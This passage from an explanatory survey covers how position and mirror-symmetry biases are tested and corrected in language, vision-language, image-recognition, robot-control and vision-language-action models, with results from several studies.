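The dip was clearest when the prompt filled no more than half of the context window. In longer prompts, accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. The dip then disappeared, but accuracy still rose as the text got closer to the end. A model with accuracies of 70% at the start, 70% in the middle and 95% at the end has a dip of zero but a gap of 25 points between its best and worst positions, so an evaluator should report all three accuracies.

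This could explain why some earlier studies found a dip in prompts of a few thousand tokens while others found none at around 100,000. But Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such effect on simple questions near its context limit.

The length of the training texts may also matter. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Flan-UL2, an older model that processes the whole prompt in both directions before it writes, had a gap of only 1.9 points between positions when the prompt was within its training length. With longer prompts, its scores formed a U-shaped curve. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Dream-7B had perfect scores at every position up to twice its training length. From four times that length upward, it increasingly favored text near its response.

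Veseli and colleagues also asked two yes-or-no questions about each text. One text states that John's kitchen has a marble floor and that Ethan is in that kitchen. The retrieval question is whether the kitchen has a marble floor, and the reasoning question is whether Ethan is in a room with a marble floor. The models got 72–82% of the reasoning questions right when they had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 35–52% when they had not. The position of the information made much less difference to reasoning accuracy when the retrieval answer was correct.

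The researchers conclude that most of the position bias in reasoning comes from retrieval. Their test doesn't fully separate the two, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so some of the successful retrievals must have been luck. Even so, asking both questions is an easy way to learn whether a model failed to find a fact or failed to use it.

### Counting from the end of a list

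All these tests require the model to find something by its content. Finding an item by its place in a list is a separate ability, and models can fail at it even in prompts of a few words. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a list of four letters and asked for the second-to-last. The model was wrong 27% of the time when it had to answer directly.

A model can be less accurate when it counts from the end of a list than from the start. If an evaluator reverses a list and changes "third from the start" to "third from the end", the correct answer stays the same. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used random lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words, so the items themselves didn't make either direction harder. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B found the requested letter 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. Random guessing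 would score 5%.

Qwen3.5-9B was always right when the researchers asked how many items a list contained. They suggest that a model keeps a running count as it processes a list, which gives each item's place from the start, while finding its place from the end requires a subtraction. This explanation is speculative, since they did not examine the models' internal calculations.

Reasoning helped only the larger models. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 63% to 94% on the position questions, mostly because it got better at counting backward. The 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Extra training on such questions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a separate test of Python list expressions from 32.2% to 70.8%. The skill therefore carried over to code but remained unreliable.

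A perfect score on Needle in a Haystack does not show that a model has this ability. If a coding agent has to read the second-to-last entry of a log, the evaluator should test such requests directly, counting from both the start and the end, with lists of several lengths.

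## Testing image models for left and right

Flipping an image left to right can reveal whether a model changes an answer that should stay the same, such as how many cups a photograph shows, or keeps one that should change, such as which side a cup is on.

For questions like the cup count, the evaluator should compare individual answers as well as accuracy. When Cui and colleagues flipped the images for 788 counting questions, the accuracy of two Qwen models did not change. Some answers may still have changed, since accuracy stays the same if as many answers become right as become wrong.

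### The four-cell test

A question about sides has two parts that an evaluator can reverse, the image and the order of the objects in the question. Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, with both in the left half of the picture. The evaluator asks "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?" and then "Is the plate to the left or right of the cup?", each with the original image and with the flipped one. The table gives the correct answers and those of four faulty models:

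| Model | Cup, original | Cup, flipped | Plate, original | Plate, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Always answers "left" | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Ignores the image and assumes cups stand to the left of plates | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Reports which half of the picture the named object is in | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Confuses left with right | Right | Left | Left | Right |

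The model that always answers "left" is right in two cells out of four, which is what a coin toss would average, but it never gets all four right. A random guesser would get all four right on one question in 16. Three of the four faulty models answer the ordinary question correctly, so the standard test would miss them. Flipping the image alone would not catch the model that reports halves of the picture, and exchanging the objects alone would not catch the one that assumes a usual arrangement.

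The evaluator should also swap the order of the answer options to separate a preference for the word "left" from a preference for option A. This brings the number of cells to eight.

Cui and colleagues ran the flips and the exchanges as separate tests. Their counts for the 383 left–right questions, with and without the flip, divide each model's answers into three groups:

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Right on both images | Same answer to both | Wrong on both |
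|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 90% | 6% | 4% |

The two weakest models have nearly the same ordinary score but make different errors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B often keeps the same answer after the flip. InternVL3-2B changes its answer more often, but on 16% of the questions it gives the wrong side both before and after the flip. This would happen if it located the objects correctly but answered about the wrong one.

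In the three models that Cui and colleagues studied most closely, 64–93% of the errors on left–right and up–down questions persisted when the researchers swapped the objects in the question, with the model naming the same direction both times. The model may have mixed up the objects' roles, failed to find one of them, or ignored the second one, and swapping the objects doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

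Replacing the photograph with a blank gray image helps identify answers that don't depend on the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer with the blank image for 93.2% of the left–right questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 62.5% of those it had answered correctly.

### Mirroring the position code

Cui and colleagues investigated how models distinguish left from right by changing a model's information about position without changing the picture. A vision encoder processes each patch of an image in nearly the same way wherever the patch is, and gets the patch's location from a position code. InternVL3's encoder has a learned set of numbers for each location, which it adds to the patches at the start. Qwen2.5-VL instead rotates the numbers it uses to compare patches, by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. Qwen3-VL does both.

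The researchers reversed the columns in this code. In a grid *W* patches wide, with columns numbered from zero, a patch in column *w* received the code for column

*w′* = *W* − 1 − *w*

With ten columns numbered from 0, the model processes a patch in column 2 as if it were in column 7, though every pixel stays where it was. If the model then answers as it does for an actually flipped image, changing the position code alone is enough to change the answer.

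The two answers agreed on 93.2% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. If the mirrored code had no effect, the agreement would have been only 6–20%, the share of questions on which these models give the same answer to an image and its reflection.

Language models also number the pieces of an image as they process them. Mirroring those numbers changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers that were correct for both the original and the flipped image. This is weak evidence for Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model barely uses the numbers that mark columns within an image. In InternVL3-2B, the same change altered the language model's input much more and still had almost no effect.

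#### The smaller Qwen model's fallback to "left"

Qwen2.5-VL-3B also reached 87.5% agreement, but partly because disturbing its position code tends to make it answer "left", whatever the picture shows. Among the questions it had answered correctly for both images, mirroring the code changed every "right" to "left" but only 62.2% of the "left" answers to "right". A model that followed only the mirrored positions would change both equally often. When the researchers removed the column information, 99.2% of the model's answers were "left".

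The same imbalance appeared when the researchers made "left" option B, so the model falls back on the word "left" rather than the letter A. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 92.8% of its "left" answers and 97.7% of its "right" answers, so few of its answers could come from such a fallback.

#### What the random rearrangements show

With only two options, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the opposite one, so damage to the code can look like a successful mirroring. As a control, Cui and colleagues shuffled the columns of the code at random. Some shuffles reversed the order of the two objects and others kept it. If the answers depended only on that order, a shuffle that kept it would change nothing. The table gives the share of answers that changed, for questions where the model had been right on both images and the researchers could locate both objects:

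| Model | Mirrored code | Random, order reversed | Random, order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 62% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 94% | 45% | 17% |
| InternVL3-2B | 87% | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84% | 61% | 42% |

Reversing the objects' order changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than keeping it did, so the order matters. But shuffles that kept the order still changed 17 to 44% of answers, so some of the agreement with the flipped image probably comes from the disruption caused by shuffling.

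Another control swapped the left and right halves of the code without mirroring either half, which changed 78–84% of the answers. In InternVL3-2B, the swap changed more answers when it kept the objects' order (96.8%) than when it reversed that order (82.6%), the opposite of what one would expect if the answers depended on order. The model may instead respond to which half of the picture an object is in, but the experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

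A test with four options gives better evidence of direction. What'sUp, a set of photographs of objects in controlled arrangements, has the options "left", "right", "on" and "under". If a "left" or "right" answer changed at random, it would switch to the opposite side a third of the time. With the mirrored code, 72–96% of the changed left–right answers switched to the opposite side. With random shuffles, 3–39% did in the Qwen models, but 40–84% did in InternVL3-2B.

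Mirroring the code therefore does more than damage the models' answers, but the models follow the mirrored code less precisely than the 84–93% agreement suggests. Cui and colleagues point out that much of the effect follows from the encoder's design, because mirroring the code is nearly the same as moving every patch to the other side. The design does not explain where the effect is concentrated. Only four of the 32 processing steps in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder compare patches across the whole image. Mirroring the code in those four changed as many answers as mirroring it in all 32, and the last of the four accounted for about three quarters of the effect.

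Mirroring the code also harms other abilities. The two Qwen2.5-VL models could no longer read single printed words, although about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order. Their counting accuracy fell by 16 and 18 points. A mirrored code is therefore useful for investigating left–right answers, but it cannot replace flipping the image.

A model with an intact position code can still answer incorrectly, because its language model has to connect the direction to the right object. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial questions, scored 8.0 points higher than the original on left–right and up–down questions. When Cui and colleagues combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original vision encoder, the combination scored 9.2 points higher than the original model. The retrained encoder with the original language model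 scored lower than the original model. The improvement here came from the language model, though this is only one pair of models, and parts trained separately may not work well together.

### How a model learns to tell left from right

Many vision-language models use an encoder trained in the style of CLIP, a 2021 system that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings their outputs for a matching image and caption close together. *What's left can't be right* (2023) tested CLIP models of several sizes on telling left from right and found no sign that larger ones did better.

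Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, studied how a CLIP-style model can learn to tell left from right. Each image was a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, each one pixel wide. Captions used a number for each kind of object, as in "17 is on the left of 19". They kept some kinds of object out of all the two-object training images, then tested the model on pairs of those objects.

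The model learned to describe new pairs correctly if its training included enough different kinds of object. Showing it the same objects in more arrangements made little difference. One plausible reason is that a model can learn each pair separately when there are few objects, but gains more from a rule that works for any pair when there are many.

To find that rule, the researchers trained a simpler encoder with a single layer of attention, the calculation that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the result. Its attention had four parts, called heads. One gave more weight to whichever object was on the right, and others gave more weight to the object on the left. An interaction between the objects and their position codes made the weight rise steadily across the image. When the researchers removed that interaction, accuracy fell to nearly 50%. The model could still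 identify the two objects but not which side each was on.

A model needs an internal asymmetry to give equivariant answers. If an encoder treated both sides exactly alike, "17 to the left of 19" and "19 to the left of 17" would produce the same output, and no later step could distinguish them. A head that treats the two sides differently is therefore not necessarily a fault.

Captions that used both "left of" and "right of" were harder to learn. The model failed to match both correct descriptions to an image until the researchers added a second layer to its text encoder. Yamamoto and colleagues found the same steady change in attention when they used four-by-four-pixel images, but they have not shown that it explains how large models process photographs.

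### Why two-sided objects make networks treat mirror views alike

Training a network to name objects can have the opposite effect. Some cells in the face-processing part of a macaque's brain respond almost equally to left and right profiles, but differently to a face seen from the front. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in image-recognition networks.

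Researchers showed AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, nine views of each object, from one side around to the other. They compared its responses to every pair of views and measured how well the pattern of differences matched its own reflection. A score near 1 means that the network distinguishes between views but not between mirror images. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the score was below 0.1 in the early layers and above 0.6 in a later layer.

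Four training sets separated the effect of the pictures from the effect of the task:

| Training images | How the network had to label them | Treats mirrored faces alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | By kind | Yes |
| Digits from house numbers | By digit | Hardly |
| The same digits, half of them flipped | A flipped 7 is still a 7 | Yes |
| The same digits, half of them flipped | A flipped 7 is a separate category | Hardly |

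The last two networks were trained on the same images, so only the labels can explain the difference between them. None of the four sets was a collection of faces, yet a network that has to ignore orientation when it labels digits also treats left and right profiles of a face alike.

Animals and vehicles have the same effect because their left and right halves are nearly mirror images. A car facing left and a car facing right look like reflections of each other and have the same name, so the network has to give both the same label. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that this happens in two steps. First, the network learns features that are equivariant, so that flipping the image flips the map of where each feature occurs. A later layer then combines each map across the whole image, for example by averaging it, which discards the locations. If *f* produces the maps, *g* is the flip and *h* is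 the average, then:

*h*(*f*(*gx*)) = *h*(*g f*(*x*)) = *h*(*f*(*x*))

The result is invariance, which suits a network that only has to recognize a car but not one that has to determine which way the car is facing. Adding flipped copies of the training images with unchanged labels, a common remedy for unwanted asymmetry, also tends to make a network invariant.

This doesn't directly explain the errors of the vision-language models above, because their encoders are vision transformers, and the vision transformer that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested did not treat mirror views alike in this way.

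### Answering from usual anatomy

A model can also answer a left–right question from what is usually true rather than from the image, like the faulty model that places cups to the left of plates by default. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 4,878 cross-sections from abdominal CT scans. They rotated and flipped the images at random and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. They instructed the models to use the image and not prior knowledge of anatomy.

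All four models, GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, scored about 50%. After random flips, the organs were on their usual side in only about half of the images, so a model that relied entirely on normal anatomy would score about the same as one that guessed. Scoring the same answers against both the image and normal anatomy distinguishes these two cases. GPT-4o's answers to the left–right questions matched the image 50.6% of the time but matched normal anatomy 75.7% of the time, so it was not guessing.

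The researchers then marked the organs with letters, numbers or colored dots. GPT-4o reached only about 60% accuracy when the question still named the organs. Without the names, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", it exceeded 85%, and Pixtral exceeded 75% with dots. Both models could evidently compare positions in a scan, but naming the organs made them rely less on the image.

GPT-4o may have made some of its errors because it took "right" to mean the patient's right, as doctors do. The patient's right appears on the left of a standard scan, and the liver is on that side in nearly everyone. The instruction to use the image makes this reading less likely, but asking about "the right side of the picture" would rule it out. This reading doesn't explain the results for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, since neither did well even when comparing markers on a plain white background.

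Wolf and colleagues published these results in 2025, so the scores don't describe current models. The test is still useful because a few people have mirrored organs (situs inversus), and a model that answers from usual anatomy would describe their scans wrongly.

### Left hands in recordings and generated pictures

Most people are right-handed, so "right" is another common answer that models can default to. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements filmed from a first-person view, includes questions about which hand someone is using. Of 37 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro and EgoThinker-7B were more accurate when the answer was the right hand. Accuracy for the left hand ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%, and the gap between hands was usually smaller in the strongest models.

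A model that always answered "right hand" would score 100% on recordings of right hands and zero on recordings of left hands, so an evaluator should report the two scores separately. The left-hand recordings may also be harder for reasons other than which hand they show. Mirroring each recording would remove this problem, because every right hand would become a left hand doing the same thing.

Image generators take text as input, so the evaluator changes the request instead of an image. If "a person writing with their right hand" becomes "a person writing with their left hand", the hand in the picture should change too. In February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a summit in Paris that an AI app would most likely draw a right-handed writer when asked for a left-handed one. According to PetaPixel's *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing*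 (2025), his remark led many people to try it.

The fault Modi described is drawing the right hand when the request says "left". If the request does not mention a hand, drawing mostly right-handed people is not an error in itself, since most people are right-handed.

Image generators have a similar habit with clocks, which they tend to draw showing 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested 52 generators, with three clocks in each picture. Even when the prompt gave the time in digits, most pictures from the 20 current models had at least one wrong clock. Adding a drawing of the correct dial raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 points. A strong habit can therefore still override an explicit request, but these results don't show how often current generators fail to draw a left-handed writer.

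An evaluator could request equal numbers of images of left-handed and right-handed writers and have people record which hand holds the pen. They should also note any reversed writing on the page, a sign that the generator has produced a mirrored picture of a right-handed writer. Using a vision-language model instead of people would be risky, given the results for left hands in recordings.

### Uneven padding and blind spots

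Some failures of invariance come from a network's arithmetic rather than its training images. A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels wide, across an image. At the edges, part of the filter extends past the image, so most networks add a border of zeros, called padding. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can use more of this padding on some sides of the image than on others.

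The problem arises when a filter moves two pixels at a time, which networks do to shrink an image. Take a row of 224 pixels, the usual width for training image classifiers, with one zero at each end. The filter first covers the zero on the left and pixels 1 and 2, then pixels 2 to 4, and so on. It ends on pixels 222 to 224, so it never reaches the zero on the right. The same happens from top to bottom. Common networks shrink the image this way five times, each time using the zeros at the left and top but not those at the right and bottom. As a result, some of their filters become lopsided.

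With 225 pixels, the last stop covers pixels 224 and 225 and the zero on the right. A network with five of these steps uses the border evenly if the width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five networks on 225-by-225-pixel images, without adding any information to the pictures, the filters became much more symmetrical. Accuracy rose in all five networks, by 0.30 to 0.61 points.

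Padding can do more damage when a system has to find small objects. The researchers examined a traffic-light detector that recognized a light in one frame of a video and missed it in the next. They traced the failure to a band near the top of the image, where the effects of padding had spread inward. The detector gave a clearly visible light in this band a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When the researchers moved the picture up or down, the detector found the light. Filling the border with copies of the nearby pixels instead of zeros removed the blind spot.

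A left–right flip would not have revealed this fault, because flipping the image leaves a traffic light at the same height. An evaluator who suspects a blind spot should place the same object at many points across the image and map the scores, as Alsallakh and colleagues did. The problem is unlikely to be limited to one detector, since *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) concludes that most networks trained with a fixed border probably contain units that respond to it. The paper estimates that 1–3% of a model's complexity goes to detecting the edges of the image.

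## Testing robots and game-playing agents in mirrored settings

To test a robot's policy on a mirrored control task, an evaluator reflects all of the policy's inputs, runs the policy again, and compares the new action with the reflection of the old one. If the two always match, the policy is equivariant.

### Reflecting observations and actions

Each kind of quantity reflects in its own way. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, list the rules, which for a left–right reflection are:

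- Forward and vertical speeds and forces stay the same, and sideways ones change sign.
- Rotations do the reverse. Leaning forward keeps its sign, while tilting sideways and turning change sign.
- Paired parts, such as the two knees, exchange their values.
- Quantities without a direction, such as time and temperature, stay the same.

A simple example is a cart that balances a pole. When the setting is mirrored, the pole's angle, the rate at which it tips and the cart's velocity all change sign, and so should the policy's push on the cart.

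Mirroring a two-legged robot also requires swapping its paired parts. The table shows an input in which the robot has to turn left and the mirrored input, in which it has to turn right. Positive numbers mean "left" for turns, sideways speeds and sideways leg tilt, and "forward" for leg swing.

| Input | Turning left | Mirrored, turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded turn | 30° per second | −30° per second |
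| Forward speed | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Sideways speed | 0.1 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| Left leg, swing | 20° | −5° |
| Right leg, swing | −5° | 20° |
| Left leg, tilt | 4° | 2° |
| Right leg, tilt | −2° | −4° |

The left leg's mirrored tilt is 2°, which is the right leg's −2° with the sign changed. Suppose the policy responds to the original input by moving the left leg to a tilt of 6° and the right leg to −3°. For the mirrored input, it should move the left leg to 3° and the right leg to −6°. If it moves them to 3° and −2°, the right leg is 4° off. The comparison doesn't show which of the two turns is better.

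The signs of the joint angles are easy to get wrong because they depend on which direction the robot's maker defined as positive for each joint. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a table for the Unitree G1 humanoid that changes the sign of every arm and leg joint after exchanging left and right. *Green-VLA* (2026) changes only the relevant turning and sideways-tilting joints. Reflecting a state twice should return the original, but wrong signs can pass that check too. A better check is to run a simulator twice, applying an action from one state and the reflected action from the reflected state, and confirm that the results are still mirror images.

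The evaluator must also mirror any earlier actions, terrain maps and camera images that the policy receives. *Green-VLA* flips every image, exchanges the left and right wrist cameras, and swaps "left" and "right" in the written instruction.

Testing a model with memory requires another precaution, because a mirrored input could affect the model's later behavior. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tests navigation models by replaying a recorded trip and reversing the direction of a rotation that the model did not command. After each mirrored input, the test restores the model's memory and checks that the original prediction has not changed. A model passes if it turns against the rotation in both versions, so one that always turns left would fail.

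An exact match is undesirable in some states. A robot standing with its feet together is its own mirror image, so a policy that treats both sides exactly alike must move both legs the same way. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) explain in *Addressing imperfect symmetry* that such a robot could jump but never take a first step. A policy that always starts with the left foot fails the comparison but may do no harm, so an evaluator should score these states separately. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the policy a clock signal that marks its position in the stride. Reflection shifts the clock by half a stride, so no state is exactly its own mirror image.

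### Symmetry of motion and symmetry of task

Mittal and colleagues distinguish symmetry of motion, in which the left and right legs make matching movements, from symmetry of task, in which a robot handles mirrored goals equally well and in matching ways. The box-climbing robot described earlier can have symmetry of task without symmetry of motion.

A symmetric policy does not guarantee a particular gait. Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* that it can produce a walk, in which the legs are out of step, or a gallop, in which the left and right sides move together.

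The two kinds of symmetry therefore need different measurements. To measure motion symmetry, Nie and colleagues compare each joint's action with that of the opposite joint half a stride later. To measure task symmetry, an evaluator runs the robot on each goal and its mirror image and compares the success rates or rewards. Comparing reflected actions, as in the turning example, measures the policy itself and can reveal a difference too small to affect success.

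### How training magnifies a small asymmetry

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Mittal and colleagues observe that once an asymmetry appears, further training tends to magnify it. Suppose a robot happens to learn to push a box with its left front leg. It can earn more reward by turning until that leg faces the box than by trying another leg, so the other legs get little practice.

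A simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, had to push a cube to a target. The cube and target could be on any side of the robot, but the ordinary policies typically turned it around to push with the same two legs. Even when balancing a pole, a policy treated left and right differently. When the pole started flat on the right, the policy swung it straight up, but when it started flat on the left, the policy first let it swing to the other side.

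The favored side can differ between training runs. Su and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to stand on two legs and turn. Under the ordinary policy, the robot kept its right foot in front in two runs and its left foot in front in the third, so chance probably decided which foot led.

### Training a symmetric policy

**Mirrored data.** For each action the robot takes, the developer adds a reflected copy with the same reward. Mittal and colleagues found that the obvious way of doing this can make training unstable. PPO, the algorithm they used, divides an action's new probability by its old one to control how much the policy changes. Suppose the robot had a 20% chance of taking an action, but only a 0.1% chance of taking the mirrored action in the mirrored state. If training raises that 0.1% to 1%, dividing the new probability by the old one gives a ratio of 10. Mittal and colleagues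 divide by the original action's 20% instead, which gives 0.05. This works only if the policy is nearly symmetric at the start, so they begin with small random weights.

**A symmetry penalty.** The developer adds a term to the training objective that grows with the mismatch between the policy's actions in a state *s* and in its reflection *gs*:

penalty = *w* ‖*g′π*(*s*) − *π*(*gs*)‖²

Here *π* is the policy, *g′* reflects the action, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Mittal and colleagues found that a large *w* made the policy more symmetric but slowed its learning. The penalty makes the policy's behavior on the two sides more alike regardless of which side gets more reward, whereas training on mirrored data favors the better action. Zhen and colleagues reduce *w* steadily to zero during training and report better results than with a fixed value. They also penalize differences in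 the reward the system predicts for mirrored states.

To build an equivariant network, the developer makes matching connections share the same weights. For example, the left knee's sensor affects the left knee's motor exactly as the right knee's sensor affects the right knee's motor. The policy is then equivariant from the start, and training can't change that.

Mittal and colleagues compared mirrored data with ordinary training on four simulated tasks, running each goal 500 times. The gap is the largest difference in average reward between equivalent goals:

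| Task | Reward, ordinary | Reward, mirrored data | Gap, ordinary | Gap, mirrored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | −2.51 | −1.93 | 0.353 | 0.003 |
| Climb a box | 15.5 | 17.5 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Push a cube | 16.3 | 18.4 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| Turn a cube with three fingers | 2,153 | 2,285 | 75.8 | 7.9 |

Training on mirrored data raised the reward and cut the gap by at least 80% on every task. On the box and pole tasks, where the researchers also tried the penalty, agents learned faster and earned more reward with mirrored data than with the penalty.

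The door-opening results of Su and colleagues are less clear. They trained three policies with each method, using either doors hinged on one side or both kinds:

| Method | Doors in training | Average success | Best of three runs | Symmetry index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One kind | 43.4% | 44.5% | 199.96% |
| Ordinary | Both | 61.2% | 69.6% | 12.25% |
| Mirrored data | One kind | 54.4% | 87.0% | 3.02% |
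| Mirrored data | Both | 50.2% | 75.0% | 3.77% |
| Equivariant network | One kind | 65.7% | 88.0% | 0.98% |
| Equivariant network | Both | 59.9% | 74.7% | 1.65% |

Both symmetric methods almost removed the difference in performance between the two kinds of door, but the evidence that they open more doors is weak. Su and colleagues report that the equivariant network beat ordinary training by 4.47 points, but that figure compares a network trained on one kind of door with ordinary policies trained on both. When the equivariant network was also trained on both kinds, the ordinary policies did slightly better on average. The symmetric methods' results also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 37 points.

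The symmetric methods worked better when trained on one kind of door than on both. Su and colleagues think this happened because they randomly varied the friction and other properties of the simulated joints, which made some of the robots lopsided. When such a robot trained on both kinds of door, its real experience could contradict the mirrored experience.

Nie and colleagues obtained larger gains when the G1 humanoid had to follow commanded speeds in simulation:

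| Method | Speed error | Mismatch between mirrored actions | Mismatch between left and right strides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 cm/s | 0.308 rad | 0.225 rad |
| Symmetry penalty | 13.9 cm/s | 0.082 rad | 0.166 rad |
| Equivariant network | 9.9 cm/s | 0 | 0.079 rad |

The ordinary policy produced a limp, with steps averaging 13 cm on one foot and 25 cm on the other. The equivariant network's policy was perfectly symmetric, but the strides it produced still differed slightly.

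*RSL-RL* (2025), a software library for robot learning, includes a method for adding mirrored data and an optional penalty, so developers no longer have to write the method themselves. *Green-VLA* expanded 48 hours of humanoid data to 167 by adding mirrored recordings and, where the task was physically reversible, recordings played backward.

#### Results on real robots

The advantage of symmetric training was clearer on real robots. Su and colleagues tested two tasks, opening doors and turning on two legs, and their ordinary policies could not keep the robot upright in either. An equivariant policy trained only on right-handed doors opened both right-handed and left-handed ones. For turning, a policy trained with mirrored data did better than the equivariant one, succeeding in 9 of 10 trials.

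Su and colleagues attribute the difference to asymmetries in the robot itself, such as uneven weight distribution. These matter little when the robot opens a door, but a lot when it balances on two legs. A policy trained with mirrored data can adapt to an uneven body, while an equivariant network has to treat both sides alike. Mittal and colleagues found that ordinary policies on a real ANYmal robot turned so fast before climbing a box that the robot often misperceived its surroundings and stumbled. Policies trained with mirrored data climbed without the extra turns.

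### Robots that reach for remembered positions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many developers test these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations in almost the same layout, and the standard test changes that layout very little. A model can therefore score well by repeating a movement it has learned.

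Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested this by changing the objects' looks, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. In the position test, they swapped an object involved in the task with another. Their most direct evidence came when they removed a bottle of salad dressing and the robot still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood. Difficulty in reaching an unfamiliar place can't explain that movement. In a separate test, they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the robot still picked up the dressing.

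Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, compare published results with those of their own model, which has far fewer parameters. These are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

| Model | Objects look different or instruction reworded | Objects exchange places |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 90% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 88% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 21% |
| RageVLA s1 | 83% | 59% |

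A model that repeats a learned movement can pass the tests in the middle column, because the objects are still in their usual places. The benchmark's overall score includes those tests, so OpenVLA scores 52% even though it never succeeds when objects trade places or the task changes.

Scores for changed tasks are harder to interpret. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual software can give the model the old instruction while checking for the new goal, so a model that follows the instruction it was given will fail. They cite a separate test in which π0.5's success rate on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the new instruction.

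Moving an object by measured distances gives a more detailed picture. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target along one axis of the table, with 200 attempts at each distance:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

π0.5 probably does more than replay a fixed path, since it still succeeded on most attempts after a move of 14 cm. Its movements adjust to the object's position, but only near the places it knows from training. The last row makes RageVLA look worse than it is. In half of the attempts at 35 cm, the object was beyond the arm's reach, and RageVLA succeeded on 83% of the rest. An evaluator who moves objects should first check that the robot can still do the task.

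RageVLA's advantage comes partly from its training data. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on more than 130,000 new demonstrations, which they made by rearranging the LIBERO demonstrations to put the objects in random places, while π0.5 learned from the originals. RageVLA also receives a list of the objects' estimated positions. When the researchers shuffled the positions in the list but left the images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The model was evidently using the list rather than repeating remembered movements, which would still have worked.

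#### Why LIBERO-Plus scores are higher

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses from changes in layout. π0 fell from 94.2% to 70.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 77.1%. But their layout score averages the results of two changes, adding distracting objects and moving the target. When they separated the two, π0 and four other models lost little from the distractors and much more from moving the target, so the combined score understates the effect of moving it. The moves may also be smaller than the exchanges in LIBERO-PRO, where π0 never succeeded.

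Newer models have improved less on layout changes than on other changes. *StellaVLA* (2026) averages 85.1% over the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. It beats a comparable model by 23.5 points when the camera moves, but by 0.1 point when the layout changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds on 98.2% of the original tasks and 58.4% of those with a new layout. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drops by 21.3 points to 67.3%, which the paper attributes to the model's limited ability to adapt movements to new positions.

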